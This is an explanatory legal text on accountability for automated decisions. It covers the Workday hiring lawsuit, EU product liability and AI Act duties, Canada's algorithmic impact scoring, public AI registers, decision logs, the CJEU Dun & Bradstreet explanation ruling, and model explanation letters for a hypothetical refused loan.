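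American discrimination law covers employers, their agents and employment agencies. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that a software vendor is none of these. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed in July 2024. She didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency, because the plaintiff, Mobley, had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But she found that it could be an agent if its customers had handed over to it the traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Mobley alleged that the software took part in these decisions and did more than apply an employer's criteria by rote.

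At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers using it don't. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as an agent.

A later ruling left the vendor more exposed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 22 June 2026 on the claims under California law. Workday had argued that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own actions on an employer's behalf, so the applicants need not first prove a case against each employer. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a separate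 ruling on age discrimination, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Proving the claim has been harder than establishing whom to sue. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over forty to join a collective claim because she thought they could rely on common evidence about whether the system had a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantaged older applicants, even if unintentionally. More than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants.

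Workday now calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and there is no evidence the software scored most of the applicants who joined the case. It also argues that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the applicants obtained for the case don't include it.

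These are one side's arguments. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates. The applicants can't expect much help from the government. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the federal employment regulator to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private claimants must therefore fund their cases and obtain the records themselves.

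### Software as a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives claimants more help with evidence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless.

Suppose an insulin pump with built-in AI gives a patient a dangerous dose. She must prove that the pump was defective and that the defect harmed her, but the evidence is in the manufacturer's files. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the pump was defective. It also presumes a defect if the pump didn't meet mandatory safety requirements, or if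 an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm.

Even with the documents, a patient may be unable to prove how a complex model went wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. If several firms are liable for the same injury, such as the makers of the pump and its software, she can claim the whole sum from any of them.

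The Directive also deals with Matthias's learning machine. When a court judges whether a product is defective, it considers the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. The manufacturer has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but national law may exclude it.

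The Directive doesn't help Leila or OQ because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal files, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses a job or a loan therefore has to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law and whatever national courts allow.

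### One refused loan

Suppose that in the spring of 2028 Tomas asks his bank for a €9,000 loan to replace a boiler. A data supplier wrongly lists him as owing €140 for a previous tenant's phone bill. A scoring company uses this entry and gives him a score of 571. The bank automatically refuses anyone below 600. The scoring program is new enough for the AI Act's high-risk duties to apply, and the scoring company is its provider.

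| Firm | Duty | Evidence it holds | Contract clause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Keep personal data accurate, correct mistakes and pass corrections on to recipients (GDPR) | Who reported the bill, when, and against which name and address | Reveal the source of a disputed entry within five working days; send corrections to the scorer; keep a copy of the old entry |
| Scorer | The provider's duties (AI Act); the duties of a decision-maker if the bank draws strongly on the score (GDPR) | The data behind the 571 points, the model version, the weights and the test results | Save the version and inputs for every score; give them to the bank or a regulator on request; announce updates in advance |
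| Bank | The deployer's duties (AI Act); an answer to Tomas about the refusal | The cut-off, its other lending rules, and how often staff overrule the score | Tell the scorer how far the score settles applications; forward complaints; reconsider the loan after a correction |

Without these clauses, each firm can answer Tomas honestly without helping him. The bank tells him that his score was too low. The scorer truthfully confirms that it processed the phone bill correctly, and the supplier says it doesn't make lending decisions. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation required to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies commonly log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, the settings or the thresholds. If the scorer has updated its model since the spring, recalculating the score may not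 reproduce the 571.

With the clauses in place, the bank forwards the complaint, and the scorer identifies the phone bill as the entry that lowered Tomas's score the most. The supplier checks the name on the bill and sends a correction. The scorer recalculates the score with the saved version of the model and gets 612, and the bank reopens the application.

The bank's duty to report how it uses the score is the easiest clause to forget. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the scorer's legal position depends on that use, which only the bank knows. A scorer that doesn't ask may be making automated decisions about thousands of people without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

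Tomas can't enforce a contract that he didn't sign, and the firms may settle among themselves who pays for the mistake without telling him. The GDPR gives him his own rights to demand a correction, complain to a data protection authority and claim compensation for his loss. If more than one firm is responsible, he can recover the full amount from any one of those responsible, and it is then up to that firm to recover the others' shares.

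### Explanations that move the blame

The bank also has to give Tomas reasons, but Lima and colleagues argue that explanations a program produces after a decision may shift blame away from the people who built the system.

When a system explains its decisions, some of the blame may move to the system itself. People judge one another partly by the reasons they act on, so a system that gives reasons seems to have intentions of its own. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed software that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. Some blame may also move to the person affected by the decision. Scholars have recommended explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if..." because they give people some control over the next decision, but someone who appears to have control also appears responsible. This control may be an illusion, as when a bank tells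 a borrower that he lacks collateral and he has no way of getting any.

Developers choose what an explanation mentions, so they can emphasise the applicant's part and leave out their own. In Tomas's case, the program's explanation might be that he would have qualified if he had paid his phone bill. This describes the model accurately but presents the supplier's mistake as his own failing. The bank and its staff may also be blamed for the developer's mistakes, because they are closer to the harm.

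The experiments behind this argument show that people blame algorithms whether or not the algorithms provide explanations. Lima and colleagues infer that explanations add to the blame, but they report no experiment of their own that tests this. Courts don't have to follow public opinion about blame, although Lima and colleagues expect it to influence legislators. Explanations can also help the people they concern. Tomas has never had an unpaid phone bill, so an explanation that cites one tells him what to dispute. Without an explanation, he would have gone on believing that he was a bad risk.

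Lima and colleagues would keep explanations, but they want an organisation to ask whether it needs them before commissioning a system. They prefer models simple enough for people to follow directly. Where a separate program has to produce the explanations, they want developers to test those explanations on the people who will receive them. A test with a few dozen borrowers would probably show the bank that its letter should say which company reported the phone bill and how to dispute it.

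## Keeping the records a later reviewer will need

Tomas's bank could correct its mistake because the scoring company still had the version of the model that gave him 571. Somebody had arranged to save it long before he complained. People who review a decision work mostly from three kinds of record. An impact assessment, which an organisation writes before it uses a system, describes whom the system may harm and how. Outsiders can learn from an entry in a public register that the system exists and what it is for. A log shows what happened in each case.

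### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal departments must assess the software they use for administrative decisions, such as whether to grant someone a permit or benefit. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes software that only helps an official decide, even by summarising an applicant's file. The requirement doesn't cover software that applies a clear legal rule without any judgement, such as a minimum age of 18, or most systems that a department built or bought before April 2020. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute.

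The department fills in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an online questionnaire, when design begins and again before launch. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Most of the points are for the data (55) and the effects of the decision (52), including how long they last and whether anyone can reverse them. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, ask how the department is reducing the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of these points can take 15% off its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels.

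The level determines what the department must do next. These are the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended:

| Requirement | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
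| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
| Final decision | Software may decide alone | Software may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Approval before use | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The deputy head is the department's most senior official, and the Treasury Board is a committee of ministers.

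Suppose a department wants software to decide claims for a disability benefit, and the department's answers add up to 90 risk points. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level III. If the department also earns 62 points for reducing the risks, just over 80% of those available, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, it would get no deduction and the system would stay at Level III. One point can therefore determine whether a person must decide each claim and whether the deputy head must approve the system.

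The scoring has two other weaknesses. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must pick the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk makes the system look safer. Consulting people earns at most 10 of the 77 points for reducing risk, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify for the deduction by earning the other 67.

In employment insurance, for example, one software program picks out claims that officials don't need to recalculate because the amount would stay the same. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists the program at Level I with a score of 30, so it needs no expert review or notice. Officials will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about her file, but nobody has to tell her that software passed over it, so she may have no reason to ask.

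A department must publish its assessment before the system goes live, and the Treasury Board can penalise departments that break the rules. But *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier count of 303 automated tools, only 4% of which had a public government assessment. Some of the others may have fallen outside the directive, so the missing assessments aren't necessarily all breaches.

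### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation covering the system's purpose and version, the main design choices, the training data, the test results and the arrangements for human oversight. The provider must finish this file before selling the system, keep it for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. The provider doesn't have to publish the file, so Leila could not read the one on the software that rejected her.

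Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they first use a system. They must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, who may be affected, what harm those people may suffer, and what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Tomas's bank would have to write an assessment, but the garden-centre chain wouldn't, even though the Act also treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk.

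The Act has no equivalent of Canada's score. The deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority and can start using the system without waiting for approval. These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, will not apply before December 2027.

### Who decides what counts as harm

In both Canada and the EU, organisations assess their own projects. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argued in 2021 that assessors choose something measurable to stand in for harm, rather than simply discovering a system's impacts, and that any harm without such a measure is left out of the document. The department with the disability software might count wrongful refusals and days of delay, but not the strain on a sick person who has to prove her illness a second time. Metcalf and colleagues want the people at risk to have a say in what the assessors measure.

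The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, also writing in 2021, was more concerned with private firms. Often only the developer knows enough to write the assessment, so the law has to give the developer some discretion. The firm's managers and lawyers may then treat harm to the public as a question of legal risk to the firm. Selbst supports assessments anyway, partly because even a firm that complies grudgingly produces documents from which regulators can learn how firms build these systems.

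The usual remedies are to publish the assessment, bring in outsiders, and give someone the power to refuse approval. There is some evidence that publication helps. In an account carried by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the World Privacy Forum, a research group, describes a Canadian immigration lawyer who reads the published assessments to find out how the immigration department's software affects his clients' cases. He can use them because he already knows which decisions to question, but a client without a lawyer would struggle to do the same.

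Canada does less to include outsiders. The expert reviewer can come from another government institution, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* only recommends including affected groups "where possible". An expert can spot a badly chosen dataset but is less likely than a claimant to know that rural doctors take two months to issue the medical certificate the form asks for.

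The power to refuse approval has a more basic flaw, because a department's own answers determine whether anyone can use it. A system that scores 50% needs no approval. At Level III the decision belongs to the deputy head, who may also want the project to succeed, and it leaves the department only at Level IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that expert reviewers examine the assessment as well as the system. That would catch some generous scoring, but not when the scoring had placed a system at Level I, which has no expert review. A better safeguard would be to have someone outside the project check a sample of the low scores.

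### Public registers

People can ask to see a system's assessment only if they know the system exists. In November 2025 Canada published its first register of AI across the federal government, listing 409 systems at 42 institutions. Das and colleagues analysed all the entries. They counted the details recorded in fixed categories, such as who uses a system and who developed it, then hand-coded the written descriptions for what departments said about the software, the office where it is used and the judgement left to staff.

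About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public. Most entries describe what a tool can do and how much time it should save. They seldom explain how staff learn to use the tool, check its results or respond to its errors. Nearly a quarter don't specify what data the tool uses, and few mention a completed impact assessment.

The border agency's SSAName3 tool, for example, flags travellers and goods as high-risk and draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Yet its entry barely describes how officers review the flags. A traveller could not learn from it whether officers may ignore a flag or must stop her.

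Das and colleagues also looked for Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used to process visa and permit applications and that critics have questioned for years. It doesn't appear under that name. The department may have left it out or listed it under another name, but either way, a lawyer searching for "Chinook" would find nothing.

The study can't show how well departments train their staff, since the researchers read only what the departments had written. The researchers also didn't measure how consistently they coded the entries, so the counts are more reliable than the interpretations. Some of the gaps may come from the form, which has questions about capabilities, data sources and expected results but no obvious place to describe human review. If so, the government could easily fix those gaps by adding a few questions.

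Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. Each record opens with a short summary for general readers, then covers who is responsible for the tool, how staff use its results, what data it relies on, its risks, and any impact assessments. But the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records were public in January 2025, almost a year after the government had announced that they would be compulsory.

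New York City has published an inventory of its agencies' algorithmic tools every year since 2022. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. To qualify, a tool must use machine learning or similar analysis, help decide or carry out policy, and materially affect the public. After meeting residents in Queens libraries, the office added questions on how independently each tool works and how often staff use it.

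Some of the entries are informative. One covers the city's child welfare agency, which handles about 50,000 investigations a year and has a special team that can review about 3,000 of them. A model picks the team's cases by estimating which children are most likely to suffer severe harm in the next 24 months. According to the entry, neither the team nor the investigators see the scores, so a parent who reads it can tell that the model doesn't directly decide what services her family gets. However, the entry doesn't include an error rate.

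Of the 58 agencies that took part, 39 reported no tools. Some may have none, and others may have AI that doesn't meet the city's definition, a possibility a city official acknowledged in testimony recorded in citymeetings.nyc's *local law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). New York State has had a similar result. Only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies declared any AI that could directly affect the public, according to Zou's *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (2026).

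The State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits the city, doesn't consider the city's list complete. In August 2026 he reported that the city had only partly carried out each of three recommendations from his 2023 audit. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), agencies still decide for themselves what to report, risk assessments are voluntary or advisory, and the public has no formal way to raise concerns. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had not finished its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

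The city's technology office replied that its latest report documented a record number of tools. That doesn't answer the Comptroller's criticism, because a rising total doesn't show how many tools are missing. An auditor could better estimate that number by comparing the inventory with the city's software purchases. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to assess the tools and set up a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026, and by August the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing about the office's work.

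### One decision on file

Tomas needs a log to find out why the bank refused him, because even a perfect register entry would not show the reason. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. It sets minimum contents for these logs only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, so a bank and its scorer have to decide for themselves what to record about a loan.

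This entry for Tomas's refusal combines the bank's and the scorer's records. The last column shows whether anyone could reconstruct the information if it were missing.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | Recoverable later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Bank application 28-04417; scorer's request 9C-2086 | Which score belongs to which application? | Perhaps, by matching names and times |
| System version | Scoring model 4.2, in use since 6 March 2028 | Which model scored him? | Only if the scorer kept dated copies |
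| Inputs and sources | Monthly income €2,850, from payslip; unpaid phone bill €140, from data supplier | Was the information right, and where did it come from? | Not once the supplier overwrites its entry |
| Output | 571 | What did the software calculate? | Only by running the same version on the same inputs |
| Threshold | 600, set by the bank's lending committee | Who decided that 571 was too low? | Perhaps, from dated minutes |
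| Person reviewing | None; automatic refusal, 11 April 2028, 10:42 | Did a person make the decision? | Only from staff members' memories |
| Reasons | Score below threshold; phone bill lowered it most | What should Tomas dispute? | Not reliably |
| Notice sent | Email, 11 April 2028, with instructions for requesting human review | Did he know that he could object? | Perhaps, from the mail system |

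The most damaging gaps in the records are a missing model version and missing inputs. Without them, the scorer could show that Tomas scores 612 today, but not whether he lost the loan in April because of the phone bill or a change to the model. The bank then could not find other customers who had lost loans through the same error.

Reasons are difficult to recover later because staff who write them down after a complaint arrives already know what they need to defend. A reason the bank recorded at 10:42 on the day of the refusal is much better evidence of why it refused him.

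"None" is a useful entry in the reviewer field because it lets Tomas see that he can rely on his rights against fully automated decisions, and lets the scorer see that the bank is relying heavily on the score. If somebody reviews a case, the log should show who it was, what they looked at and whether they changed the result. The Canadian proposals of 2024 would have departments record every time an official overrides a system, along with complaints and unexpected effects, and use these records to find faults. A single override is little evidence of a fault, but 400 of the same kind in a month probably mean that something is wrong with the model.

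This log would not reveal discrimination by age or ethnicity, because it records neither. The applicants suing Workday have run into this problem, since the company says the data they obtained don't include age. Adding age and ethnicity to every entry would let lending staff see information that should play no part in their decisions. Where lawful, the bank could store these details separately and let only the people who test for discrimination combine them with the log.

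The two companies also have to protect the entry from later changes. When the supplier corrects the phone bill, the scorer should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. Otherwise, the log will show a score of 571 that no longer matches its inputs.

AI agents need longer logs because they may take many steps before anyone sees a result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data through each inference and recommendation to the action and its effects, with a separate entry whenever one agent hands work to another. If the bank used one agent to collect documents and another to assess them, a reviewer would need the handover entry to tell which one had misread a payslip.

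The AI Act's minimum retention period of six months may be too short for the records to help. Tomas might discover the phone bill only in December, when a second lender turns him down. By then the bank could lawfully have deleted the record of its April refusal, unless another law required the bank to keep it. The bank should keep each record until the customer's time to complain or sue has run out and no dispute is open, then delete it.

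## Giving the explanation the law requires

The bank and its scorer can see from the log why Tomas lost his loan. Tomas has to ask them, and the law determines how much they must tell him. The leading European case on this question began over a much smaller sum than his loan.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which calls her CK, recounts her attempts to find out why.

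CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the decision. The agency went to court, arguing that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that CK could not understand from this how the agency had arrived at the score, and that the agency should have explained it or at least given adequate reasons why it couldn't.

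CK's victory was final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to act on it. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what the agency owed her and appointed an expert to advise it. The expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
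- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its answer. The information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account did not match the assessment the phone company had acted on. It sent its questions to the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first case.

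### What a firm must explain

CK relied on Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars had long disagreed about what this meant. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the GDPR mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but creates no duties, and some therefore saw only a limited right to be informed. The Court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case.

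The Court first compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch version requires useful information, the Romanian requires relevant information, and the German and English words can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another, so the information has to satisfy all of them. It then considered the right's purpose, reasoning that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision to properly respond to it and contest it, as the GDPR allows.

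A firm must therefore describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the addition fits the judgment, which requires the firm to explain how it got from the data to the result. A firm can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated.

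Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because the Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. But the Court didn't forbid disclosing a formula, and a claimant's expert might still want one.

For a credit profile, the Court of Justice suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address two years longer. The Court did not make this kind of explanation compulsory, and it left the Vienna court to decide whether one would be clear enough.

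CK has the right to check the data itself because a different part of Article 15 gives people access to their personal data, including the profile that the agency generated for the phone company. If that profile differs from what the agency told her, the agency must also explain the difference.

The judgment does less to help CK find out whether an explanation is true. The agency must describe what it actually did, but she has no automatic right to the other people's scores the expert wanted to use as a check. A data protection authority can demand everything it needs from the agency, so it can detect a false explanation much more easily. If nobody complains, a plausible but false explanation will probably go unnoticed.

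### When the firm claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. A company could therefore refuse a request and be fairly confident that this was lawful. The Court held that EU law rules out such a blanket exclusion, because someone has to weigh the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy in each case.

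If the firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the claimant may see. It can order full or partial disclosure, but the claimant should learn at least something. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so showing them a formula does not make it public.

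This is close to the arrangement Cofone and Strandburg recommend, in which people with something to hide do not decide on disclosure. The authority must also be able to understand what it receives. The Vienna court had to hire an expert, and an authority without one might accept a claim of secrecy because it can't tell which parts of the model competitors could use. The Court did not explain how a firm should begin the procedure when no case is open. In practice, a claimant who is refused should complain, so that the firm has an authority to answer to.

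The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises its clients to prepare simple explanations in advance, partly to reduce the risk of having to hand over their algorithms. This advice is sensible and may also help claimants, but it won't protect a company whose explanation is wrong, since an authority may need to see the model to discover the error.

### Other rights to reasons

The GDPR is one of several laws that entitle people to reasons for a decision. These laws differ most in what triggers the right and whether the person has to ask for the reasons.

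| Law | Trigger | Who must answer | Content | Deadline | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A request about an automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | The firm that made the decision, which can be a scorer | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | One month, or up to three if the request is complex | Data protection authority; courts |
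| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A request about a seriously harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | The deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Market surveillance authority |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | A request about a credit assessment that involves automated processing | The lender | The assessment, its logic and risks, and its effect on the decision | None stated, though the lender must report a refusal without delay | The national authority each country appoints |
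| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or other adverse action | The lender | The specific main reasons, or notice of a right to ask for them | 30 days after a complete application; 30 days after a request for reasons | Federal agencies; courts |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An adverse decision, for example on a job or loan, that automated technology materially influenced | The deployer | The decision, the technology's role, and how to ask for more | 30 days after the decision | State attorney general |

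Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation, so it is useful mainly when a person makes the final decision. Suppose a manager at the garden-centre chain had glanced at Leila's score and then rejected her. The chain could argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation did not apply because the decision was not fully automated. Article 86 would still cover her, because hiring software counts as high-risk.

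It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties for them. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so read literally, it began to apply on 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that puts a hiring or credit system in that class won't apply until 2 December 2027, so a claimant shouldn't count on Article 86 before then. Even afterwards it may be hard to enforce, because the Act's list of fines for particular breaches leaves it out and any fine will depend on national law.

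Article 86 also barely specifies what a good answer contains. The EU's Digital Services Act is more precise. An online platform that removes a post must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automation, which rule the post broke and how the user can seek redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing example of a record with prescribed content for every decision. It also cites studies showing that platforms differ widely in what they report to the European Commission's public database, so precise rules do not guarantee consistent answers.

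The recast Consumer Credit Directive is easier to trigger than the GDPR. EU countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. It covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the result. The consumer can also give her view and ask the lender to review the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the two laws' wording is similar enough for the GDPR to guide what a lender must explain, which would make the judgment in CK's case relevant here. However, the Directive binds lenders only through national law. It would not have helped CK, because a contract to pay for a continuing service, such as a phone line, does not count as credit.

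In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to send a notice within 30 days, without being asked. The notice must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to request them. Under the rules that implement the Act, the lender can't give "you failed to reach the qualifying score" as a reason. But it doesn't have to say how much each reason counted or what would have changed the result. A notice to Tomas might list only "delinquent obligations". He would have to ask the credit bureau, which a separate law requires the lender to name, to find out that this meant a phone bill.

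The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the agencies that enforce the Act, explained in two circulars how this applies to AI. In 2022 it said that lenders could not use a model's complexity as an excuse for failing to give specific reasons. In 2023 it warned them against choosing the closest reason on a sample form if the real reason was something else. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The statute and its rules did not change, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. Applicants can also still sue without the bureau's help, for their losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but they no longer have a clear official statement to show a lender that disagrees.

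Colorado's SB 26-189, which replaces a broader state AI law passed in 2024, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Besides requiring an explanation, it lets people correct wrong data and ask for human review. It covers jobs, housing and other important decisions as well as credit. Consumers can't sue under it, so if a company ignores them, they depend on the attorney general to act.

### A change still under negotiation

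EU legislators are also considering changes to the GDPR. The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus, is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is already law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The change would have let a firm treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The Commission also wanted to let firms refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. Because the right to an explanation is part of the right of access, a firm might refuse to explain a decision by claiming that the customer wants evidence for a lawsuit.

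The change to Article 22 has met resistance. An early draft from the Council, which represents national governments, appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the omission. In Parliament, a June draft report largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier committee text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

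The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, notes that talks can't start until Parliament has its own position. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish employers' organisation, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament then paused its work because its largest party group was split. For now, the existing Article 22 and the judgment in CK's case still stand.

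### Two replies to Tomas

Suppose Tomas asks the scoring company why he got 571. Because his bank automatically refuses anyone below 600, the scorer is itself making the decision under the SCHUFA judgment and owes him an explanation. This reply would fail the Court's test:

> Dear Tomas,
>
> Thank you for your request. Our automated system gave you a score of 571, based on your finances and payment history. It weights each factor appropriately using a recognised statistical method. We enclose the general formula, but the exact weights are a trade secret. Your bank made the lending decision, so you can contact the bank with any further questions.

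This one should pass:

> Dear Tomas,
>
> On 11 April 2028 we gave your bank a score of 571 for you. The bank automatically refuses applicants who score below 600.
>
> We used two pieces of information about you. One was your monthly income of €2,850, from the payslip you gave the bank. The other was an unpaid phone bill of €140, which our data supplier reported under your name. We enclose your full credit profile, with the supplier's contact details.
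>
> Our program compares this information with the repayment records of past borrowers. A higher income raises the score and an unpaid bill lowers it. The phone bill lowered yours by 41 points. Without it you would have scored 612. With the bill still on file, you would have needed a monthly income of about €3,300 to reach 600.
>
> If you tell us the bill isn't yours, we will ask the supplier to check it. You can also ask for a member of staff to review the refusal, and explain to them why you disagree. If you are unhappy with this reply, you can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

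The table marks the differences.

| Point | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Two broad categories | Both entries, with their sources |
| How the scorer used them | "Appropriate weight" and a general formula | The direction of each effect, and the size of the one that mattered most |
| What would have changed the result | Nothing | The score without the bill, and the income needed with it |
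| Trade secrets | The scorer decides for itself to withhold the weights | Tomas gets a full answer without the model's formula |
| How to contest the refusal | Sends Tomas to the bank | Correction, human review, complaint or court |

Some of the second reply goes beyond what the judgment requires. The Court suggested, but did not require, describing how different data would have changed the result. Other parts of Article 15 require the scorer to name its source and mention the right to complain. Together, these details give Tomas something he can use, whereas the first reply is no more informative than what CK received in Austria.

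The scorer might worry that a competitor could collect hundreds of these letters and reconstruct the model. The scorer could reveal less by calling the phone bill's effect "high" instead of giving the 41 points. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* accepts such ratings in its advice to companies that manage workers by algorithm. It also warns them not to use complex inferred measures, such as a risk score, to obscure the underlying data. If the scorer had told Tomas only that his "payment reliability" was low, he still wouldn't know about the bill.

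The scorer also writes "without it" instead of "if you had paid it", which avoids the shift of blame that Lima and colleagues warned about.

### When the firm stays silent

If neither the bank nor the scorer replies, Tomas has to take the matter further himself:

1. He should send a dated request to both firms, since he may not know which of them made the decision in law. He asks for his data, his credit profile and an explanation under Article 15. He also asks them to keep the April records. The request is normally free.
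2. He waits one month. A firm can take up to two months more if the request is complex, but it must tell him so, with reasons, within the first month. If it refuses, it must give reasons and tell him how to complain.
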